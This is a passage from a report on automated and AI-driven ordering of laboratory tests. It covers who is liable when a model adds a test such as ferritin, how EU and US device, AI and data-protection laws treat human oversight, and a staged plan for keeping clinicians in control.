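The guidance suggests that laboratories track their 30 most common tests and look for the cause if any of them grows by more than 10% in a year. A ferritin model would probably exceed that threshold at once. In the Boston data, doctors ordered ferritin with about 122 of every 1,000 blood counts. At the stricter setting in the earlier table, the model would order 238 tests, including 62 that doctors also ordered. If doctors kept ordering as before, the total would rise to 122 + 238 − 62 = 298, an increase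 of about 144%. The laboratory would have to show that these tests were useful, because HHS OIG considers a laboratory that has contributed to unnecessary testing to have a duty to change its practice and tell the physicians.

A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by not charging for ferritin, which costs little to measure. That would protect Medicare's money but would not help a patient whose result nobody read.

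### Software that supplies the reason

A claim for payment also needs a diagnosis code giving the reason for the test. HHS OIG warns laboratories against computer programs that insert these codes without diagnostic information from the clinician. In a lawsuit described in G2 Intelligence's *September 2024 Labs in Court* (2024), a whistleblower alleged that several laboratories had used an automated method to add codes chosen to match the tests. The government put its damages at about $108 million, and the laboratories settled for an amount based on what they could afford.

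The ordering software that Beqaj and colleagues promote attaches a diagnosis code and a medical necessity score to every order. Unlike codes added later in the laboratory, these appear while the doctor is still placing the order and can correct a wrong one. When they ran the software on past requests, they counted it as a success if it found either a more suitable test or an alternative code that met Medicare's rules. A more suitable test may help the patient, but a new code for the same test only helps the laboratory get paid, unless the original code was wrong. A doctor who accepts whatever code the software offers may certify a reason for the test that she never had.

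### When a laboratory can rely on the doctor's order

The most important recent ruling is *US, ex rel. Omni Healthcare Inc. v. MD Spine Solutions LLC* (2025), from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and part of New England. It applied the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly bills the government for something it doesn't owe. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

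OMNI, a Florida medical practice, sent MD Labs nearly 600 requests for urine tests between 2017 and 2019. MD Labs ran PCR tests, which detect the genetic material of bacteria and cost far more than the traditional culture. OMNI then sued, arguing that the PCR tests were unnecessary. But OMNI's owner, Craig Deligdish, had told his assistants to order PCR even when the clinician had asked for a culture, because he wanted to strengthen a fraud case against the laboratory.

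The court ruled for MD Labs, holding that a laboratory can generally rely on a doctor's order to show that a test was reasonable and necessary, and that the accuser then has to rebut this. The judges reasoned that laboratory staff do not examine or diagnose patients. They feared that without this rule, laboratories would delay care by double-checking orders, or run cheaper tests than the doctor had requested.

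MD Labs won, even though some orders did not reflect what the treating clinicians had chosen, because it had a request from a doctor's office and no reason to doubt it. A laboratory would probably have the same protection if a language model drafted an order and a doctor signed it unread. It would be in a much weaker position if its own software added the test, because there might be no doctor's order to rely on.

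Under the ruling, a doctor's order does not always protect the laboratory. The First Circuit quotes *Bertram*, an earlier decision in which another appeals court said that an order does not protect a laboratory that knows its own actions have made the test unnecessary. It also cites a case against Boston Heart Diagnostics, which a judge allowed to proceed because the laboratory had allegedly used false marketing and pre-printed forms to get doctors to order unnecessary tests. A laboratory that designed test suggestions to increase its sales could face a similar claim, even if doctors signed every order.

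OMNI also complained that MD Labs' forms offered only panels that tested for 17 or 19 bacteria and other germs. The court rejected this complaint because OMNI had no evidence that the panels were too broad, but left open whether bundling tests on a form can create liability. That question matters for any software that presents ten tests for a single signature.

A model's settings could also be evidence of what the laboratory knew. With a decision threshold of 0.10, the laboratory accepts in advance that nine in ten patients exactly at the threshold will not need the test. A whistleblower might call this reckless, and the laboratory could reply that doctors also order many tests that turn out to be unnecessary, and that a small chance of serious disease can justify testing. That seems a fair defence of the threshold, but it doesn't answer the objection that no treating physician made the decision.

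### Paying for tests that nobody had considered

Two settlements over tests on tissue samples come closer to automatic ordering. A pathologist normally examines a sample with a routine stain before deciding whether it needs further stains. According to the Justice Department's *Inform Diagnostics Agrees to Pay $16 Million* (2022), the laboratory admitted that it had routinely and automatically run additional tests before a pathologist's review. Nobody had determined whether the individual patient needed them. The practice lasted from 2013 to 2018.

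The second settlement is larger but harder to interpret. According to the Justice Department's *Arkansas Pathology Laboratory and Its Owners Pay $30M to Settle Allegations*, from June 2026, the government alleged that Advanced Pathology Solutions had staff order special stains automatically before a pathologist had seen the routine one. The government also accused the company, which ran small laboratories inside gastroenterology practices, of paying kickbacks for referrals, so the $30 million was not only for unneeded stains. The settlement included no finding of liability. A former client, a gastroenterology practice in Atlanta, paid $4.75 million in a separate settlement earlier that year.

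Some pathologists would object to treating every early stain as abuse. *Medical Necessity Requirement Bites Anatomic Pathologists* (Mazer) reports that the College of American Pathologists regards when to order a stain as a matter of medical judgement. Mazer takes a settlement of about $600,000 with a North Carolina practice as a sign that the Justice Department may disagree. Settlements do not bind other courts, though, and companies often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

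These laboratories followed blanket protocols. A laboratory using a trained model might argue that its software makes an individual determination because it uses dozens of facts about each patient. This argument has some force against a charge of testing everyone alike. It is weaker against Medicare's ordering rule, which depends on who orders the test, not on how carefully software selected the patient. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

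### Running the test correctly

In the ferritin example, the laboratory measured the right substance in the right patient's blood and reported the result correctly. It is less clear that the laboratory is also responsible for the model. The federal rules require laboratories to monitor the quality of the steps before measurement, including the test request, and to correct problems they find. These rules could reasonably cover software that generates requests.

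The difficulty is clearer if the model starts to miss patients after the laboratory changes its analyser, as described earlier. The laboratory knows about the change, and the supplier knows how much the model depends on each measurement. The ordering doctor knows neither, so it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for the missing tests.

### Acting on the result

The man with bowel cancer was harmed because nobody acted on his result, and the payment rules do not determine who should have. Medicare assumes that the doctor who orders a test will also use it, which did not happen here. In the United States he would normally sue for negligence under state law. He would have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person in that position would have done, and thereby harmed him.

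His doctor is the obvious defendant. The low ferritin was in a report on her patient, and in a man of 70 it calls for investigation. She could reply that she never requested the test and had no warning of it. That defence seems weak if the result was clearly marked abnormal on the page she was reading. It would be much stronger if the result arrived a day later, after she had reviewed the blood count and closed the report.

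The laboratory could say that it sent an accurate result to the treating doctor, as it does with every other test. But it chose to produce a result she wasn't expecting, and Mrazek and colleagues had warned laboratories that doctors may overlook added tests. A court might therefore expect the laboratory to do more than add a line to its report, such as phoning her or labelling the test as an addition. The supplier of the model has the easiest defence, because the software correctly picked out a patient who needed the test.

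The laboratory might also argue that it caused no harm, because without the model nobody would have measured the man's ferritin and he would have learned of the cancer just as late. The man would reply that someone had the result, and that he would have been treated earlier if they had acted on it. His argument seems better, since he is complaining about the neglected result and not about the test. Awkwardly, though, a laboratory that never adds a test can't face this claim, even if its patients fare no better.

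No court seems to have decided a case in which a patient was harmed after a trained model ordered a laboratory test. The American cases above are all about payment, and a judge in a negligence case would not have to follow them. A laboratory that was entitled to rely on a doctor's order when billing may still have been careless towards the patient.

### Negligence and product liability in Europe

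European law has no special rule for the man's case either. Adler, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *EU AI Act*, an opinion paper for the German laboratory medicine society, explain that neither the AI Act nor the EU's two regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests gives patients a separate civil claim against a hospital or laboratory that uses AI. The European Commission has also withdrawn its proposal for a directive on AI liability. That leaves national law, which in Germany allows claims for breach of contract or wrongful injury and, in serious cases, prosecution for negligently injuring or killing someone.

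According to Adler and colleagues, a user of AI, often the treating physician, might breach a duty by lacking the skill to operate the system, failing to verify its output, or misinterpreting it. Failing to use an available system could also be a breach. Whether a doctor is at fault depends on the standard of care, which German courts base largely on what doctors do in practice. At present few doctors would expect a laboratory's model to add a ferritin test. If such additions became common, a doctor who did not look for them would be harder to excuse.

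The man's doctor saw, or should have seen, an ordinary laboratory result. She never saw the model's prediction, so none of these breaches quite describes her. The more relevant principle is what German lawyers call the horizontal division of labour, under which specialists who treat the same patient can generally rely on each other to do their own part. She could trust the laboratory to measure ferritin correctly, but it is much less clear that the laboratory could trust her to act on a test she had not ordered. Adler and colleagues say that such principles still have to be reconciled with the growing use of AI.

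They also think fixed rules written by laboratory staff probably fall outside the AI Act. But a patient whose doctor overlooks an abnormal free T4 result has much the same negligence claim whether a fixed rule or a trained model added the test.

The software's manufacturer can also be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it where the claimant shows that it is likely.

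This would help a patient whose model stopped working after a faulty update more than it would help the man in the example, whose model made no mistake. He might argue that the LIS was defective because it displayed added results where doctors were likely to miss them, but the manufacturer would probably blame the laboratory's settings or the doctor's inattention. National courts have not yet applied the new directive to such software.

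### Who should be responsible?

The First Circuit's reasoning supports leaving the decision, and responsibility for it, with the treating clinician, who has met the patient and can weigh a result against everything else she knows. This arrangement also gives the patient one person to hold to account. It works well for suggested and drafted orders, because the clinician can refuse the test. But it would make her responsible for automatic orders she had no part in, while the laboratory that made them would have little reason to be careful.

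Laboratory specialists who want the final word on which tests to run should accept more of the responsibility. American laboratories have escaped liability for unnecessary tests on the ground that they do not make medical decisions. A laboratory director who sets a decision threshold for thousands of patients is making a medical decision, and can hardly claim the same protection. Adler and colleagues, laboratory professionals themselves, say their profession should not hand over its medical responsibility to AI tools. But the director can't examine the patients or make sure they come back for treatment.

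A hospital that runs both the laboratory and the clinic can do more, because it chooses the software, decides where results appear, and can pay staff to follow them up, as the London hospitals did for hepatitis B. If it employs both the doctor and the laboratory staff, the patient may also be able to sue it without first working out which of them was at fault. But many doctors, including the one in the example, send their samples to an outside laboratory.

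The case for holding vendors responsible is strongest when the model itself is wrong, because a vendor can see errors across many customers and correct them all at once. It is weak when a customer has chosen an unsuitable threshold or has not arranged follow-up.

For the ferritin test, it seems fairest that whoever switches on an automatic order remains responsible for the result until a clinician knows about it and has accepted it. The man's first claim would then be against the laboratory. If the laboratory could show that his doctor had opened a message about the low ferritin and done nothing, the claim would be against her.

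## What do medical-device and AI laws require of human oversight?

The man whose doctor overlooked his low ferritin can sue only once he has been harmed. Device and AI laws apply to the software itself before anyone is harmed, and some require that a person be able to stop it. In the European Union, whether that requirement covers the ferritin model may depend on who built the model.

The two EU laws that matter most are the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) and the AI Act. The IVDR covers products, including software, for examining samples from the body, and sorts them into classes from A (lowest risk) to D. For most classes, the manufacturer needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale. The AI Act covers AI systems of all kinds and reserves its main oversight duties for those it classes as high-risk. *Treat AI Act as part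 of EU 'regulatory lasagna' for devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes the lawyer Erik Vollebregt, who complains that the laws use different terms for similar roles. For instance, the "manufacturer" of a device is the "provider" of an AI system.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a diagnostic product that contains or consists of an AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if the AI system is either a regulated product itself or a safety component of one, and if that product needs a third-party assessment. The table applies these conditions to three systems.

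| | Fixed rule: free T4 if TSH is abnormal | Ferritin model bought from a supplier | Same model built and used by one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnostic device? | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Notified body needed? | No | Yes, in class B or above | No, if the hospital meets the in-house conditions |
| High-risk? | No | Yes, if it is a device in class B or above | No, according to current guidance |

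### The fixed rule

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that the AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. The central requirement is that the software "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Adler and colleagues, writing for the German laboratory medicine society, conclude that static rules in an LIS are unlikely to meet it, because the guidelines exclude systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

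That seems right for free T4, but the test should be whether the software does more than carry out rules written by people, not whether it is static. Under the definition, an AI system *may* adapt after deployment. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that self-learning is therefore optional. A random forest that never changes after installation is as static as the free T4 rule, but it is clearly an AI system.

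Even software that follows rules written by people can count as AI. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* lists expert systems among the techniques that can make software an AI system. Data Protection Report adds that the guidelines discuss early expert systems for medical diagnosis. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, supports this wider reading. It includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of AI technologies that notified bodies may assess, and it has a separate data rule for high-risk systems developed without training a model.

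iLFT, the Scottish liver pathway, shows how hard the line is to draw. EU law doesn't apply in Scotland, but a hospital in Germany could adopt the same rules. iLFT's developers call it an expert system, but people wrote every step, and the software only carries them out. The exclusion probably covers it, but a laboratory could not be sure of this from the guidelines, which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

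The single decision tree from Verona is harder to classify. Software derived it from patient data, so its rules were not "defined solely by natural persons", although a laboratory could enter it into the LIS as a series of fixed rules. Under that test, two laboratories running identical rules could have different duties because a committee wrote one set and software derived the other. The guidelines do exclude some simple methods. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a program that predicts a price from the average of past prices, which is considerably simpler than the tree. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from an Irish civil liberties group, objects that the guidelines exclude any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if it uses machine learning.

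A fixed rule that falls outside the AI Act may still be a device under the IVDR, which applies whether or not software is AI. The consultancy Johner Institute interprets the official guidance to mean that flagging abnormal values, filtering them or passing data on does not make an LIS a device, but complex rules and calculations usually do. The free T4 rule is close to flagging a value and passing on an instruction. iLFT looks much more like a device because it gives the GP possible diagnoses.

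### The model from a supplier

The purchased ferritin model is an AI system because it learned its rule from records. A regulator would probably also treat it as a diagnostic device, though a supplier could object that it only requests a test and provides no diagnostic information. Team-NB's *Software Qualification under the IVDR* (2025), from an association of notified bodies, quotes an official description of software that analyses one or more of a patient's test results together to provide diagnostic information. The model bases its request on an estimate drawn from the patient's blood count and earlier results, and the purpose of the request is to find iron deficiency.

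Guidance 2025-6 from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, treats an AI diagnostic device as high-risk whether it is in class B, C or D, because devices in all three classes need a notified body (MDCG, 2025). Some software that seems fairly routine falls into these classes. RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* places a program that calculates HbA1c from an analyser's measurements for diagnosing diabetes in class C.

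Suppliers have an incentive to describe such a model as an efficiency tool. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. This rule covers only components of other products, so it would not help a supplier whose model is a device in its own right. That supplier would have to show that the model isn't a device at all. The intended purpose stated in its manuals and advertising would be important evidence, and an advertisement promising to catch missed iron deficiency would make the supplier's case difficult.

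This classification is the same whether the model suggests a ferritin test or orders it, so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk class by having a doctor click to confirm the order.

### The model built by the hospital

If a hospital's own staff develop the same model and use it only there, the IVDR exempts it from most requirements, including assessment by a notified body, as long as the hospital meets the conditions in Article 5(5). MDCG concludes that such a device is not high-risk under the AI Act, and Adler and colleagues read the guidance the same way.

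The reading fits the Act, which makes a required third-party assessment one of the conditions for high-risk status. The Commission's draft guidelines leave a little room for doubt because they describe the decisive factor more broadly, as "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" through a third-party assessment or an equivalent mechanism. Under the draft, a manufacturer also can't escape the high-risk class by choosing a different assessment procedure. The argument that a hospital does much the same when it builds a model that would need a notified body if sold seems weak. That part of the draft concerns manufacturers who may assess their own products if they follow official standards, whereas the in-house exemption is part of the IVDR and has its own conditions. The draft doesn't mention hospitals' own devices, and neither it nor MDCG's guidance is binding.

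The result is hard to defend on safety grounds. A model makes the same errors in the same patients whether a hospital builds it or buys it, yet the AI Act requires human oversight only for the purchased version, which has had more outside checking. The exemption is especially relevant to test ordering because hospitals and universities developed most of the trained models described in this report. MDCG acknowledges the "inherent possible risks" of in-house AI and promises more guidance on it.

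A hospital using a device it made in-house must still meet the IVDR's basic safety and performance requirements, have a quality management system, and run its laboratory to the international standard ISO 15189 or national equivalents. It can't transfer the device to another legal entity. From 2030 it must also justify using its own device when an equivalent one is on the market. The AI Act's general duties also apply, including a duty to support staff in learning about AI. The Omnibus has softened this duty so that it doesn't require any particular level of knowledge.

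### The reform proposed in December 2025

The European Commission wants to loosen the conditions for in-house devices, as Cobbaert, Neumaier and colleagues (2026) describe in *EFLM position statement on the proposed 2025/0404(COD) IVDR Amendment of Article 5.5*. A hospital would no longer have to show that no equivalent product is available. It could transfer a device to another health institution if patient safety or public health justified it. An accredited laboratory could cite its accreditation instead of declaring that each device meets the safety requirements.

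The European laboratory federation supports the reform because, it says, about 9,000 of some 40,000 tests disappeared during the move to the IVDR, and hospitals need their own tests for rare diseases. That is a good argument for a rare-disease test that no company wants to sell, but a much weaker one for a model that adds ferritin to thousands of routine blood counts. Under the new wording, hospitals might be able to share such a model with other hospitals without review by a notified body, if they could justify the transfer on health grounds.

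The proposal would also put some software in lower risk classes. If a purchased ordering model dropped to class A, it would no longer need a notified body or count as high-risk under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports a further plan to make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. The Omnibus has already made a similar change for machinery, so most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly, but it did not make this change for diagnostic devices. The Omnibus also did not enact the IVDR proposal, which still needed the approval of Parliament and the Council in spring 2026.

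### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of a high-risk system. The provider must make it possible for people to oversee the system while it is in use, through controls built into the software, measures for the customer to put in place, or both. The people assigned to this task must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally
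- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities need only be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. MDCG gives the example of a surgical robot that should not let anyone intervene when stopping would endanger the patient. A laboratory would seldom have such a reason to withhold a stop control from its staff.

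Switching off the whole ferritin model is easy to arrange, but overriding a single order is harder. If the LIS sends the order straight to the analyser, the test may be finished before anyone has seen the order. Staff could then withhold the result, but they couldn't undo the test. To make an override possible before the test runs, the supplier could have the LIS hold each added test for an hour, or let a clinician exclude a patient in advance. Article 14 does not specify either method, and it allows automatic orders because it does not require a person to approve each one.

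Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, suspend use if the system may endanger health, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. As far as it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. A laboratory that replaced its blood count analyser would therefore have good reason to check how the model performs with the new measurements.

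The deployer will often be the laboratory, and neither article requires it to choose the ordering clinician as the overseer. MDCG warns that a "deployer" under the AI Act differs from a "user" under device law, who is the professional or lay person using the device. A laboratory could put one of its scientists in charge of the stop button and comply in full, even if the GP first learned of the added test from the report. The scientist might be better than the GP at noticing the model's errors, but would know less about whether a particular patient needed a ferritin test.

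Following the articles also does little to show whether oversight works. A laboratory can train its staff about automation bias and give them an override without measuring how many wrong orders they catch. The logs would help a laboratory measure this, but the Act does not require it to.

The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and it gives people a right to an explanation. Both provisions apply only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, but not ordinary laboratory devices. MDCG still writes that the rules on oversight and transparency reinforce the need to inform "affected persons".

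### When the duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I, including the IVDR. The rules therefore apply to the purchased ferritin model from 2 August 2028. MDCG's guidance still gives 2 August 2027 because it predates the change. A model that ranked emergency patients by urgency could fall under both annexes. MDCG says that Annex I prevails for a medical device, which suggests the later date, although its answer concerns how to assess the device.

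Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private laboratory that installed a ferritin model in early 2028 and never significantly changed its design might never have to comply. This gives laboratories and suppliers a reason not to improve an old model, even when new analysers or patients have made it less accurate, because a significant redesign would end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That may include some public hospitals, but the Omnibus doesn't specify which.

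The duties could also become narrower before they start. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device laws already protect people well enough to limit some of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. The MDCG says the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, which suggests caution about such limits. The regulations require software to be safe to use, which is less definite than requiring that a named person be able to reverse its output.

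### Does data protection law cover test orders?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, but for decisions based on health data they normally require the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, together with safeguards.

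An automatic order is a decision made without human involvement, whether it comes from a fixed rule or a trained model. Article 22 applies only if the order also affects the patient significantly enough, which is harder to judge. Adding a free T4 test to a blood sample probably does not. An HIV test could, though the effect arguably comes from the infection rather than the order. The case is stronger when a decision denies care. The Dundee service used an added test to take patients off a waiting list, which decided whether they would see a specialist. If software alone made such a decision in the EU, Article 22 would very likely apply. It might also apply to a rule that cancels a test if the patient had no practical way to get it.

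A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a doctor signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a model's probability might count as the decision if doctors sign whatever the model proposes. European data protection authorities have also said that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to laboratory tests. For most cheap added tests, the answer would probably depend first on whether the decision affects the patient significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

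### The American approach

American device law makes more of the difference between suggesting a test and ordering one. Under a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitoring device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
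3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them for a decision about an individual patient.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026.

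Suppose the ferritin model displays a card that advises the doctor to order the test. The model uses reported blood count values, which the FDA distinguishes from the raw signals an analyser processes, so it probably meets the first two conditions. The third condition was harder to meet with a single suggestion under the 2022 guidance, which expected a list of options. Under the revised guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It isn't clear that ordering ferritin is the only appropriate choice for a patient with a probability of 0.31.

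The fourth condition is the main obstacle. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe, in plain language, the intended patients, the inputs, the logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in validation. The doctor should also be able to see the relevant facts about the patient and what information is missing. A card that reads "ferritin advised, probability 0.31" would fail. It would have a much better chance if it showed small red cells and a falling haemoglobin, cited a guideline, and warned that the model has no information about symptoms or drugs, because the doctor could then reach her own conclusion from the same facts.

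A random forest may be unable to meet this condition, even with SHAP, whereas a fixed rule would be far easier to review. The condition is also harder to meet in urgent cases, because the FDA considers that a clinician who must act at once may not have time to examine the reasons. The same suggestion could therefore qualify in a routine clinic but not in an emergency department.

An automatic order more clearly falls outside the exemption, because it gives the doctor no recommendation and the laboratory acts before she can review the basis for the order. The software is a device only if it is also intended for a purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. A model that orders ferritin tests to find iron deficiency probably is one. Its supplier would then have to work out which device requirements apply, whereas the same model might need no FDA review if it only made suggestions that a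 doctor could check. An assistant that chooses tests for patients also falls outside the exemption, which covers only advice to health professionals.

Software that drafts orders can qualify, but the fourth condition concerns what the software enables the doctor to review, not whether she reviews it. If the software drafted ten tests and clearly explained each one, it could stay outside device regulation even if most doctors signed all ten orders without opening any of the explanations.

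## Which arrangements would keep clinicians in control?

Even where the law requires human oversight, a hospital has to decide who approves an ordering model, who can refuse its tests and who receives the results. Suppose a hospital laboratory handles 1,000 outpatient blood counts a week, and its director wants a model to add ferritin tests. Doctors already order ferritin for some of these patients. The model would add it for another 50 a week, and 15 of those results would be low. All figures about this hospital are invented.

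The hospital could introduce the model in four steps, moving on only when the results of one step justify the next.

| Step | The decision | Who takes it | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the rule | Which patients, which test, what threshold | A committee in which the clinicians who will receive the results have a majority | The conditions, exceptions, threshold and reasons, with an expiry date |
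| Silent run | Whether the model works on local patients | The committee, after a report from staff who did not build the model | Every prediction, the model version, the doctor's own orders and any ferritin result |
| Suggested orders | Whether this patient needs the test | The ordering clinician | Each suggestion, the response, and reviewers' verdicts on a sample |
| Automatic orders | Whether the model may order ferritin by itself | The committee, for a fixed term | Each added test, any cancellation, who received the result and when |

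### Approving the rule

The committee first has to agree on what the model is for. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (Clarke, Bunch and colleagues, 2026), a policy report from the Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), an American professional body, recommends starting with the clinical purpose, the patients, the decisions the system will support and the setting. For ferritin, the rule might cover adults who have a blood count at an outpatient clinic, haven't had a ferritin test in the past six months and don't take iron. The last condition could be a problem, because a model like the one in Boston has no information on drugs. Unless the LIS can get a drug list from the EHR, the committee has to drop the condition and accept some pointless tests.

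Most clinicians would struggle to vote on whether the threshold should be 0.10 or 0.20. The laboratory could instead show them anonymized cases with predicted probabilities around each figure and ask which patients they would test. If they would test nearly everyone near 0.20 and hardly anyone near 0.10, the threshold belongs between the two. They might also want to test a 70-year-old man at a probability they would ignore in a 25-year-old woman, in which case the hospital needs two thresholds.

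This takes a few hours of clinicians' time, and the European survey described earlier suggests that many won't give it. The committee also can't agree on behalf of doctors who join later, so the hospital has to publish the rule where any doctor can find it.

*Mandatory Reflex Testing*, a list of rules for tissue samples, shows what a written approval can look like. Under one rule, the laboratory sends certain samples to the Mayo Clinic for further analysis if they contain amyloid, an abnormal protein deposit. The rule is marked "MEC Approved March 2025", which presumably refers to a hospital's medical executive committee. A rule for breast cancer makes an exception for patients who have both a lower-risk and a higher-risk tumour. The laboratory doesn't automatically test the lower-risk one, and the rule gives the reason, which is that the higher-risk tumour will determine the treatment.

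An approval should also expire. *Policy Lab Reflex Testing*, an older policy from the large American healthcare organisation Kaiser Permanente, provides for reviews of whether reflex testing practices are still appropriate and comply with the rules. A trained model needs such reviews more than a fixed rule does, because its performance can change while the wording of the approval stays the same.

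### Running the model unseen

In the second step, the model runs on every new blood count, but nobody treating the patients sees its predictions. Clarke and colleagues want hospitals to validate AI systems on their own patients, whether they bought the system or built it. ADLM asks for more here than the EU's AI Act, which largely exempts models that hospitals build for themselves.

A European checklist can help the staff decide what to record. *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine*, by Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues, adds six items on laboratory data to an existing checklist for medical AI. The combined list covers the analyser, the measurement method and units, whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, and how closely the new patients and methods resemble those in the training data. Staff who used it would probably notice if the hospital's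 limit for low ferritin differed from the one used in the model's training data, as the limits in Verona and Boston did.

To find out whether the model's extra tests would detect iron deficiency, the laboratory has to measure ferritin in leftover blood from patients whom the model picked and the doctors did not test. If a share *p* of the results is low, the number of patients needed to estimate that share within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

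*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

With *p* = 0.30 and a margin of five percentage points, *n* = 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025 ≈ 323. At 50 patients a week, that takes about six and a half weeks. Estimating how many deficient patients the model misses takes many more tests. If 5% of the patients whom neither the model nor a doctor picked had low ferritin, the laboratory would need about 1,825 results to estimate that percentage within one percentage point.

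For these tests, the hospital would probably need approval from an ethics committee and perhaps the patients' consent. It should also decide in advance who will tell a patient's doctor about a low result, since the doctor of a 70-year-old man with low ferritin, for example, needs to know about it. If the laboratory skipped the extra tests and only compared predictions with orders, about 97 patients with low ferritin would go undetected in those six and a half weeks. That is a drawback of waiting, although these patients would be no worse off than before the hospital had a model.

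### Suggestions first, then a short list

In the third step, doctors see the model's advice and decide whether to order the test. The hospital could randomise which patients the advice appears for, as Stanford did with SmartAlert, and ask reviewers to judge a sample of accepted and refused suggestions. If doctors spent 30 seconds on each suggestion, 50 suggestions a week would take them 25 minutes in total across the hospital.

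Missed diagnoses are a bigger drawback. Doctors followed about half of one laboratory's written recommendations to complete a hepatitis C diagnosis. If they also followed half of the recommendations for ferritin tests, at the same rate for patients with and without a deficiency, seven or eight of the 15 deficient patients a week would go without the test, or about 195 over six months. A hospital whose model did well in the silent run therefore has a good reason not to stay at this step indefinitely.

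Automatic orders should cover only tests that the committee has named. Clarke and colleagues recommend matching oversight to clinical risk, but they grade whole systems, and one system can order tests with very different consequences. A reasonable list would leave out HIV, pregnancy, PSA and genetic tests, because patients may want to discuss them first.

Ferritin is a hard case because the test is harmless, but a low result in an older man may lead to an examination of the bowel. The committee could restrict automatic orders to younger patients, but older men are among those who stand to gain most from the test. It seems better to include them, because the doctor and patient can still decide together whether to investigate further.

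If the laboratory later wants to add a test such as vitamin B12 to the list, or the supplier delivers a new version of the model, the change should go through the silent run again. This delays improvements by weeks, so the committee may want a faster procedure for correcting known errors.

### Ways to refuse a test

The earliest chance to refuse comes when the doctor orders the blood count. The order screen could list "blood count" and "blood count, with ferritin if the software advises it" as separate items, much as doctors in Dundee can choose between the ordinary liver panel and iLFT. The doctor would then decide before anyone draws blood, and could ask the patient. The hospital should preselect neither item, because many doctors would leave a preselected one in place. If the choice takes three seconds, it adds 50 minutes of doctors' time per 1,000 orders, or 50 minutes a week at 1,000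 orders a week. If doctors chose the plain blood count for a fifth of patients, and those patients were as likely to be deficient as the rest, the laboratory would miss three low ferritin results a week. Some of those refusals would be right, for example if the patient already takes iron.

A cancellation period would give doctors a later chance to intervene. The laboratory information system would tell the doctor that the model proposes adding ferritin, hold the test for 24 hours, and run it unless she cancels. Every added result would arrive a day later so that doctors could cancel a few of the tests, and laboratory staff would have to store the tubes and return them to the analyser. A day's delay seldom matters when testing an outpatient for iron deficiency, but it would make the arrangement useless in an emergency department.

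The bigger weakness is that the test goes ahead if the doctor never opens the message. The hospital should record unopened messages separately and not count them as agreement. It is unclear how often doctors would cancel a test. The cancellation period would be most useful for tests with serious consequences, but those shouldn't be on the automatic list. For ferritin, the choice on the order screen gives the doctor more control with fewer drawbacks.

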